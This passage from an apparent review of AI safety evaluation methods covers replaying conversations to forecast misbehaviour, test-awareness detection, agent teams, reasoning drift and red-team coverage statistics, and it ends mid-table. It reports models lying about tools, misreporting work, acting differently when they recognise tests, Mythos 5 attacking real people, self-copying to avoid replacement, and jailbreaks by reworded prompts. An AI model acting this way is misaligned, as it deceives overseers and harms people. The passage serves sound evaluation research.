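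*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) extended the comparison to 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Searched prompts used rarer tokens than readable prompts, and a probe could tell the two apart with high accuracy using only a few of a layer's activations. The researchers also converted each layer's state into a prediction of the next token. In the instruction-trained models, the predictions for a prompt and its twin were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply at the end.

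Disabling the activations that best distinguished the two types of prompt affected both about equally in most layers. If the models relied on a separate pathway for gibberish, disabling them should have hurt the searched prompts more. A probe's ability to recognise searched text is therefore weak evidence that the model has a special mechanism for it. The difficulty for evaluators is that two inputs with the same answer can produce quite different activations at the layer that a safety probe reads.

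The more recent *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) supports the noise-filtering account, at least for damaged prose. Garg and Beck deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions for five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but left the words needed for the answer unchanged. They then copied activations from an undamaged run into the damaged one to see where this changed the output. The copies had the most effect at the damaged words in early layers and at the intact words in later layers. The researchers also trained small models only on clean number sequences, and these coped with damage too, so the ability doesn't require training on noisy text. However, a misspelled question is very different from a string assembled by a search.

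### Evidence from current models

All seven models in Duan and colleagues' question-answering experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on current models in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*. They asked models to compress documents without regard to human readability, and the models mixed languages, emoji and mathematical symbols. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, perplexity rose from 7.7 on the original passages to 109 on the compressed ones. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate. This comparison covered only ten passages and 30 questions.

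Models could also often read each other's compressed text. On 214 questions about long passages, Claude scored 94.9% with the originals, 94.4% with versions compressed by GPT-5.4, and 76.6% with versions compressed by Kimi. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Kimi may be partly due to how much each model cuts, since GPT-5.4 compressed text the most cautiously in a separate test.

These inputs count as machine-generated because no search was involved, so they don't show how well optimized gibberish transfers to the models of 2026. In the same work, two agents that exchanged compressed messages used 39% to 44% fewer tokens and kept at least 96.6% of their original score. Developers who pay by the token therefore have an incentive to allow such messages, and unreadable text that carries meaning could become common even without an attacker. Models' normal prose is also becoming harder to read. *Why is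 AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that many frontier models use constructions that English grammar allows but that are unlike human writing and hard to follow.

Unreadable text that affects one model may not affect another. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines prompts for models that match text with images, and describes gibberish found by search as a code specific to one model. It reports that readable prompts transferred better between models. An evaluator therefore has to measure the text's effect on the model being evaluated.

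### The four-version check

An evaluator can check this by asking the model harmless questions about four versions of the same passages and comparing its accuracy on each version. A hundred short passages about invented people and companies are enough to start with, each followed by a question in plain English. The four versions of a passage should be about equally long, with the same question, settings and scoring.

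1. **Natural.** The passage as written.
2. **Shuffled.** The same words in random order, with a few symbols added to match the length of the searched version.
3. **Random.** Tokens drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary. *Layer by Layer* (2025) gives a recipe for intermediate steps, in which each token of the original has a chance p of being replaced. At p = 0.1 the text is lightly damaged, and at p = 1 it is pure noise.
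4. **Searched.** A string from which open models can best reconstruct the passage, found by a search like that of Duan and colleagues. The search needs access to a model's internals, so an evaluator of a closed model has to run it on open ones and see whether the strings transfer.

If a search takes too much compute, the evaluator can reasonably use compressed text in the style of Zhu and colleagues instead, but should report that the test used machine-generated text.

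Some questions should have answers that depend on word order. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) gives the example of "The earth revolves around the sun", which can become "The sun revolves around the earth" when its words are reordered. A reader who sees only the second sentence can't tell that the first was meant. A question about which of two companies bought the other works in the same way, because the words without their order don't show which company was the buyer.

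Short questions are a better test than asking the model to restore the whole passage, because the answer format can hide much of what the model is able to extract. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), models restored only 21% of scrambled fixed expressions when they also had to explain them, but 43.5% in a smaller test without the explanation. *Language Re-generation* (2026) also reports that recovery from full shuffling collapses on longer sentences.

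The random version shows how often the model gets the answer without any help from the passage. The share of the passage's usable information that survives in another version is then:

recovery = (accuracy on that version − accuracy on random) / (accuracy on natural − accuracy on random)

Suppose a model scores 95% on natural text, 50% on shuffled text, 10% on random text and 80% on searched text. Recovery is then 47% for the shuffled version and 82% for the searched one. The words without their order account for a little under half of the information, and the search adds another 35 percentage points. With 100 independent questions, each accuracy is uncertain by up to about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so small differences between versions mean little.

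| Pattern of accuracy | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Random is close to natural | The model doesn't need the passage to answer | Replace the questions |
| Shuffled is close to natural | The questions depend on the words but not on their order | Add questions that depend on order |
| Searched is close to shuffled, and both are well above random | Surviving words explain the effect | Add scrambled and damaged text to the safety tests |
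| Searched is well above shuffled | The searched text carries usable meaning beyond its loose words | Add searched text to the safety tests as well |
| Searched and shuffled are both close to random | The text confuses the model, or the search was too weak | Try the searched strings on the models that produced them |

In the last case, strings that work on the models used in the search but not on the system under test are probably codes specific to those models. If the strings fail on every model, the evaluator has learned little about the system and needs to run a larger search.

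Unreadable inputs can still be unsafe when a model scores low on searched text, because a string can change the model's behaviour without conveying a message. Examples include gibberish that reward models overrate and suffixes that weaken a model's internal refusal signals. A model that scores high may still refuse a harmful request it extracts from gibberish, so refusals need a separate test on the same kinds of text.

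## Comparing behavioural evaluations with the inputs a deployed system receives

A kind of input that an evaluation omits matters more if the deployed system receives it often. A chatbot's developer can measure how often from its own records, and can also run a new model on real conversations people had with the old one. These conversations give much better evidence about ordinary chat than fixed lists of test prompts, which can differ greatly from what people ask. This approach is harder for inputs that come from tools, other agents or the model itself.

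### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues call this method deployment simulation. It has five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation up to that message (the prefix).
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close to the real product as the developer can make it.
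3. An automated audit looks through the replies for types of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. The developer adds any new types to its list and fixes a grading prompt for each. A grading model then counts the replies that show each type, and their share is the forecast for the released model.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the observed rates with the forecasts.

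Here Q is close to a sample from P, so the linking assumption is modest. It requires that users send the new model roughly what they sent the old one, and that the simulated setting behave like the product. The last step tests both conditions. It doesn't test the graders, because a type of misbehaviour the grading model fails to detect will be missing from both the forecast and the observed rate.

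The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can miss problems that develop over several turns. In early trials, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Accuracy in ordinary chat

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, meaning that the researchers fixed them after the model's release but before looking at the observed rates. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in hindsight.

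Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The observed rates ranged from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, so the correlation could be this high even if individual forecasts were wrong by a factor of two or three.

The comparison with prompts selected for having provoked misbehaviour before rests on 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the selected prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the selected prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. These prompts produced no extremist replies from any of the models, so they predicted no change, while the real rate rose 18-fold, fell by more than half and then rose almost sixfold. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. The real rates of extremist content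 were never above 5 per 100,000 replies, but these cases show that a test set with no failures can miss every change in use.

A simpler forecast, which assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model, was harder to beat. The table compares this forecast with the simulation for five types of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Simulation's forecast | Observed rate |
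|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

By the researchers' scoring rule, the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. The real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 11 categories, and the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of those, compared with only 3 of the other 9. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but a developer can't know in advance whether it will.

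The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast, so assuming no change would have been far more accurate. However, the researchers found that their automated audit of simulated replies would have caught this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. The method can apparently reveal a new problem even when its estimate of how common the problem will be is badly wrong.

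Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such failure.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because users sent the new model different things, or because the simulated setting differed from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 in the simulator a second time, on prefixes from its own conversations after release. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second run and R the real rate. Then:

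F / R = (F / S) × (S / R)

F and S come from the same model in the same simulator, so F/S measures the error from changed prefixes. S and R come from the same model and the same population of conversations, so S/R measures the error from the simulated environment. These errors can cancel out, so if changed prefixes double the rate and the environment halves it, the forecast will look accurate despite both errors.

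The researchers suspect that the environment errors, which account for most of the largest misses, came mainly from a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users. They have since fixed it. A developer can look for such faults before release by replaying the outgoing model on its own conversations. If the simulator doesn't reproduce that model's known real rates, its forecasts for the new model are suspect too.

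Changed prefixes mattered less, but this comparison involved successive models in the same product, only months apart. The researchers warn that it is not evidence about larger changes, such as giving a model powerful new tools. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than it did between models. Updates to the developer's instructions may explain part of this variation. A developer should probably still draw prefixes from the most recent weeks.

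### Public chats as a substitute

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. They had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in private traffic.

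For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11, and the correlation with real rates was 0.65. This is a good result for conversations that were two to three years old. An outside evaluator could use these forecasts to learn which ordinary chat failures are common and which are rare, but should allow for an error of about tenfold in any single rate. When the grader couldn't see the model's private reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

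The forecasts were poor for six categories that the researchers associate with agents: misreporting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. This figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6-fold one, which covers these six categories and only two others. A few very large errors probably account for much of the 37-fold figure, so it is evidence that the forecasts can fail badly but not a measure of the typical error.

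The problem is partly that WildChat conversations are short. About 67% of the sample had two user messages or fewer, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such chats give a model few chances to misreport a tool's output or claim that it has finished a long job. The real rates in this comparison also came from ChatGPT, where agent-like tasks are much less common than in Codex. The forecasts therefore failed even in a product with fairly light tool use, and claims about a coding agent that rely on public chats should be checked against that agent's own traffic.

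### Tool results and long tasks

Replaying an agent's session is harder than replaying a chat, because the next input depends on what the agent does. If the new model opens a file that the old model didn't, the saved session won't contain that file's contents. Rebuilding every file and service as it was at the time is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the evaluation is meant to predict.

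Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, and gave the imitating model four aids:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same request
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool requests and their results
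- read-only access to network services

A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and chose the one it judged to be real. Without the aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to those in the real sessions.

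These results are encouraging, but the sample included only sessions for which the researchers had the complete code. The judge and the imitating model were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may have overlooked the same flaws. The original session helps least when the new model takes very different actions, which is also when new kinds of failure seem most likely. The researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so evaluators should also keep the outages and error messages from the original sessions.

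### Recognising a test as a test

Because some models behave differently when they recognise a test, Williams and colleagues gave complete sessions to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the sessions from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

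Any evaluator with access to real traffic can use this to compare Q and P quickly. A model that misbehaved in exactly those sessions that the detector labels as real use would misbehave in about 95% of real sessions and in at most 1.1% of the tests. Nobody has suggested that GPT-5.2 does this, but the test results alone can't rule it out. If a detector fails to separate the two sources, that is weaker evidence that they are alike, because a better detector might succeed. Replayed conversations did well on this check, with a detection rate close to that of real traffic.

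A detector that looks for signs of a test may pick up signs that the model missed during the test. In the alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of sessions, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Newer models may recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses results that Anthropic published for its Mythos 5.2 model. Investigators with interpretability tools linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of automated audit sessions, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the measured failure rates are too low or too high, or by how much.

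Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model concludes that the situation is unreal.

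### Text that other models wrote

Agents increasingly read text written by other models, including web pages, product descriptions and messages from other agents. Models appear to favour such text. In a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product. Each model chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

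*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) found that models had little if any extra preference for their own text. It re-analysed the results for products, research abstracts and film summaries, separating this preference from the general appeal of each writer's text and the general leaning of each chooser. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Using a different model as the reader would therefore not remove the bias towards model-written text. The order of the two descriptions decided about 40% of items in a typical run, but the study showed every pair in both orders.

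All five models are now old, but related findings are more recent. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that models prefer model-written summaries, even those from smaller models, and that the preference is stronger when the summary has less in common with the human one. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers favoured model-written research papers. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judge scored model-written stories above human ones, but human readers disagreed with the judge. These findings give evaluators a reason to vary who wrote the test documents, because an agent that weighs human-written sources sensibly may trust model-written ones too much. They don't show that a model is more likely to obey a harmful instruction written by another model.

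In a team of agents, models also write the instructions. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical specifications less well. Transcripts suggested that agents working on a narrow part of a problem lost sight of constraints that applied to the whole.

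*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents for five Claude models. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but the data made it impossible to do both. Either a single agent received the whole task, or a project manager split it into eight parts and gave each part to a different agent running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

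The results were very different when the agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So no fixed correction can turn a single agent's result into a forecast for a team, even when both use the same model.

Part of the explanation is that no agent in the team took responsibility for the whole. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice harm and to try to fix it. Averaged over models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and the gap fell to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. The explanation was weaker for the recommender. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead and have the manager write down safety requirements for everyone. Reviews and group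 chats did not reliably help.

In these experiments, each agent received an input with most of the context removed, whereas the usual single-agent test supplies all of it. This difference is what matters for a safety claim. The experiments don't show that model-written wording was at fault, since a human manager who divided the work in the same way might have produced the same gap. The researchers did not test this.

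Messages between agents can also be false. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The group did worse with separate agents in every environment. In a personal-assistant setting, the shared agent fulfilled a specific user's request about twice as often. The separate agents stalled, overrode each other's actions and made up claims. These are mostly failures of coordination rather than safety, but an invented claim in one agent's message becomes an input to the next agent. An evaluation that contains only truthful messages does not cover such inputs.

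### A model's own reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, so their own words are among their inputs. These words may stop resembling human writing. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the divergence of a model's output from human language:

drift = the average over prompts x of D(H(z, y | x) ‖ M(z, y | x))

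Here z is the reasoning and y is the answer. H is the probability that a person would write them, M is the probability that the model would, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Nobody can calculate H exactly, so the definition is useful mainly for proofs.

The researchers compare two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model imitates worked examples, which limits how far it can drift while still matching them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model earns a reward only for a correct final answer. The reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning is worded, and the researchers prove that drift then has no upper limit. The proof shows only that large drift is possible without any loss of reward.

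Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. They conclude that developers may have to choose between readable reasoning and better performance on the hardest tasks. The theorem supports this less than it seems to, because the definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. People sometimes make mistakes, so a model that gives the right answer with near certainty diverges enormously from H, even if it reasons in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They argue that if a model produced human-like reasoning and then a correct answer to a problem people can't solve, the words in its reasoning would have changed their meaning.

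Their experiment is more informative about readability. They trained three small models on school arithmetic with both reinforcement learning and supervised training, five times each. They then cut off the resulting reasoning at ten points and asked other small models to guess the final answer from what remained. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

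Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. The researchers infer that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of two models with a third that may differ from them in other ways. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the readers were small models rather than people. After reinforcement learning, separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma also had more difficulty following each other's reasoning. A monitor built from a separately trained copy of the model it watches may therefore be unable to follow that model's reasoning.

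Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of unintelligible reasoning that the evaluation group METR found in GPT-5, so the problem is not confined to small models. One passage doesn't show how often this happens, but an evaluator could estimate the rate by grading a random sample of reasoning with the scale in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). The scale scores legibility (whether a person who speaks the user's language can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer). Separate scores are useful because reasoning in another language can be complete but illegible to the user, and fluent reasoning can leave out the decisive step.

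Unreadable reasoning would also weaken deployment simulation, because the graders often rely on a model's reasoning to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or hide their intentions.

### Questionnaires, audits and agents

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are weak evidence of how an agent built on the same model will act. Predicting the agent's behaviour from them requires assuming that the model's answers match its behaviour inside a scaffold (the software around an agent's model). They call this assumption scaffold-generalization.

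One example is a model that could copy itself to avoid being replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model is told that it will be retired tomorrow and that it has the access to make a secret copy of itself, then asked whether it will. A real agent would instead see a stream of lunch plans, office chat, a fire safety policy, an email about a new model and a file on how to install it. No one would point out the dilemma or offer a choice of two answers.

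Besides receiving different inputs, the agent has many more possible actions and can combine steps that each look harmless. It gets feedback from its surroundings over a long period, and the scaffold changes how it reasons by adding plans and memory. A questionnaire predicts the agent's behaviour only if none of these differences changes that behaviour.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the same model in chat and as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents, and one in which standard safety training fixed a misaligned model's behaviour in chat but not in agent tasks. Other evidence they cite is weaker. For example, tools and scaffolds make models better at maths and programming, but greater ability doesn't show that a model's values or tendencies have changed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum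 and Young acknowledge that their case is preliminary and the question still open. Later simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues support their case, since Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

Sheahan and Carroll, however, found that ordinary chats and elaborate scenarios put models in almost the same order, so simple tests may capture more than the critics allow. They had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in artificial multi-turn conversations. Petri's software-generated scenarios target serious problems such as deception and undermining oversight. For the 11 models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 means identical order,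 and the rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the two methods agree, but don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up, complying too readily or handling uncertainty badly. In that case the methods agree because both measure general quality, and neither ranking provides much evidence about rare, serious failures.

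There are also more mundane reasons for caution. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models, although an older OpenAI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates. Both sets of scores also follow a similar trend over time, which alone would produce some agreement.

Much of the questionnaire argument would hold even if the rank correlation were perfect. If every model failed ten times as often when acting as an agent, the ranking would stay the same and every predicted failure rate would be wrong. Petri's conversations are also tests, so their agreement with another test doesn't show that either matches real use. A buyer choosing between two chatbots can reasonably give the agreement some weight, but a developer who claims that an agent rarely causes harm needs failure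 rates from the agent's own tasks. Researchers could begin to separate the two explanations by ranking models on Petri's most serious failures alone. If the WildChat ranking still matched, a broad tendency towards safety would be a more credible explanation.

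## Judging what a red-team result covers

Replayed conversations are good evidence about ordinary use, but few of them involve a person determined to make the model fail, so developers rely more on red-teaming to assess misuse. Suppose a developer reports that twenty experts spent two weeks on a model and found nothing serious. How reassuring this is depends on which inputs the experts tried and how likely they were to find a flaw if one existed.

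### The coverage argument

The step from such a result to a safety claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The testers were capable and tried hard.
2. Their search reached the kinds of input that matter.
3. They found few failures.
4. Therefore, few failures remain.

A developer can support the first premise with the testers' qualifications and hours, and the third with a count. The second premise, the linking assumption, is harder to support because testers can list the inputs they tried but not the ones that never occurred to them. More skill with the same kind of input doesn't help, because someone who is very good at talking a chatbot out of a refusal may never see how it reacts to a corrupted log file.

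If the testers write every attack as an ordinary message, the second premise is in effect the assumption that the model's other inputs are no more dangerous than ordinary messages. A developer can make this assumption without noticing, because topic lists, automated attackers and standard prompt sets can all make a search look broader than it was.

### Topic lists and fluent attackers

Testers often track coverage by topic. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses a "Coverage Score" that counts how many of six threat categories a run activates. A run could get a perfect score using only well-formed English questions. If the model also receives web pages, tool output and other agents' messages, the six categories and four input sources make 24 combinations, and typed questions cover only six of them.

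The instructions testers receive also affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions were a single sentence, others ran to more than 500 words, and some never defined a harmful response. The researchers then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to name different harms at different levels of detail. One attacking model followed all 45 versions, making a total of 22,500 attacks on five open models.

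Feffer and colleagues found that changing the harm named in the instructions changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. A low success rate may therefore reflect the instructions almost as much as the model, and they call coverage "largely a design decision, not a discovery". They tested only three harms and five models, so the exact factors are uncertain.

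More specific instructions sometimes led to fewer successful attacks. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, and about 5% of the time when they named a narrower type. The researchers think that naming a notorious hazard makes the model more likely to refuse. A detailed list of such hazards can make a well-guarded model seem safer than vaguer instructions would, even though the list looks thorough.

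Automation increases the number of attacks more reliably than their variety. The review includes 190 automated methods, but the researchers excluded searches that involve neither prompts nor a specially trained attacker. In the included methods, a language model typically writes the attacks, so even a million attacks may all be readable text. *AutoPI* (2026) adds that automated red-teamers tend to settle on a few strategies, and recommends reporting coverage alongside the success rate.

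### What 520 clean prompts can show

Even with the right kind of prompts, a clean result can be strong evidence or almost none. Kaur measures its strength with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result if the model is risky divided by its chance if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds.

Take AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with their suffix attack. Suppose that a risky model fails on 1% of such requests and an acceptable one on half as many. If the model under test fails on none of them, the likelihood ratio is:

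(0.99 / 0.995)^520 ≈ 0.073

The odds that the model is risky fall almost 14-fold. Someone who started at 50% should now put the probability at about 7%. The table repeats the calculation for rarer failures, always comparing a risky model with one that fails half as often.

| Risky model's failure rate | Chance that the risky model passes all 520 | Chance that the acceptable model does | Probability of "risky" after a clean run, starting from 50% |
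|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 49% |

A model that fails on one in 10,000 prompts will usually pass a test of 520, so a pass is almost no evidence against that failure rate. Even when the alternative is a model that never fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.95.

The same method can be used to interpret a single failure. At the 1% rate, one failure in 520 is evidence for the acceptable model, because the risky one would fail about five times. At 0.01%, one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is risky, while a clean run barely changes them. Kaur calculates that a clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.13%. Above that rate, clean benchmark results are useful evidence, contrary to critics who dismiss them as worthless.

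How strong the evidence must be depends on the stakes. Suppose releasing a risky model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be risky or safe before testing. The developer then needs a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or lower. Reaching it takes 915 prompts with no failures if the failure rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can change belief within a fixed testing budget. Scoring or summarising the same results differently cannot raise it. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a run without failures can halve the odds that the model is risky only if a risky model would fail more often than about once in 70,000 prompts. For rarer failures, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

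Comparing two models takes more data than judging one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% in the old model to 0.5% in the new one, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With only the prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%. More prompts may not be enough. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates often don't support comparisons of safety between systems, because the conditions for a valid comparison are rarely met.

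### What fixed prompt sets leave out

All of these calculations concern the failure rate on prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another common set, with 9,089 opening messages from real chatbot conversations. On a scale where 1 means identical, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 by word counts and 0.19 by a neural measure of meaning. Their similarity to the real messages was only 0.057 and 0.055 on the same measures. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real messages, so using both does not provide a sample of real use.

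The gap between the benchmarks and ordinary chat matters for a claim about average behaviour, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad tests of misuse. Hostile requests should look different from ordinary chat, and prompts on any narrow theme will resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation. Kaur notes that the benchmarks could be far from ordinary use and still be close to real attacks. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. The comparison also used only the first message of each conversation, so its results don't apply to tool output.

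A prompt set can cover the right topics and still be misleading because of its wording. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that common safety datasets rely heavily on expressions that openly signal bad intent ("trigger words"). They compared how often ten models failed on the original prompts and on versions without these words.

| Prompt set | Average failure rate, original prompts | Average failure rate, without trigger words |
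|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

A low score on the original prompts is therefore mainly evidence that a model refuses openly worded requests. It poorly predicts how the model responds when someone rewords the request. The new versions were fluent and did not come from a search against the ten models, so the linking assumption failed even though all the inputs were readable.

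The trigger words may not explain the whole difference, because the new versions also differed from the originals in other ways. GPT-5.1 both wrote the new versions and judged the answers. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attacks are rarely worded as openly as those in the datasets. This is plausible, but checking it would require the same missing collection of real attacks.

Many AdvBench prompts are near-copies of others, and merging them leaves 207 of the original 520. If a model's response to one prompt in each group determined its responses to the rest, a run with no failures would lower the odds of a 1% failure rate by a factor of only 2.8, not 14. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.57% to 1.4%. Near-copies probably provide a little extra information, so the true figures lie in between.

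Older models had a similar weakness. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2025), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, reported success rates of 82% on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5, using natural questions related to ones the models refused. They had not tuned the questions to defeat either model. They picture possible inputs as roughly nested regions, with the safety training data at the centre, surrounded by web-like text, then all meaningful text, and finally every possible string. A developer could describe a prompt set by form as well as topic by stating how many prompts come from each region.

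### Weighing an adaptive campaign

Adaptive searches, which change in response to a defence, have repeatedly broken defences that passed fixed tests. A developer who wants strong evidence about misuse therefore needs adaptive testers, but must also weigh their results differently.

Kaur starts with two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a risky model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the evidence that the model is acceptable, measured in bits, is:

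n × log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

Each bit halves the odds that the model is risky. The rates in this table are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real procedures.

| Procedure | Success against a risky model | Success against an acceptable model | Clean trials | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
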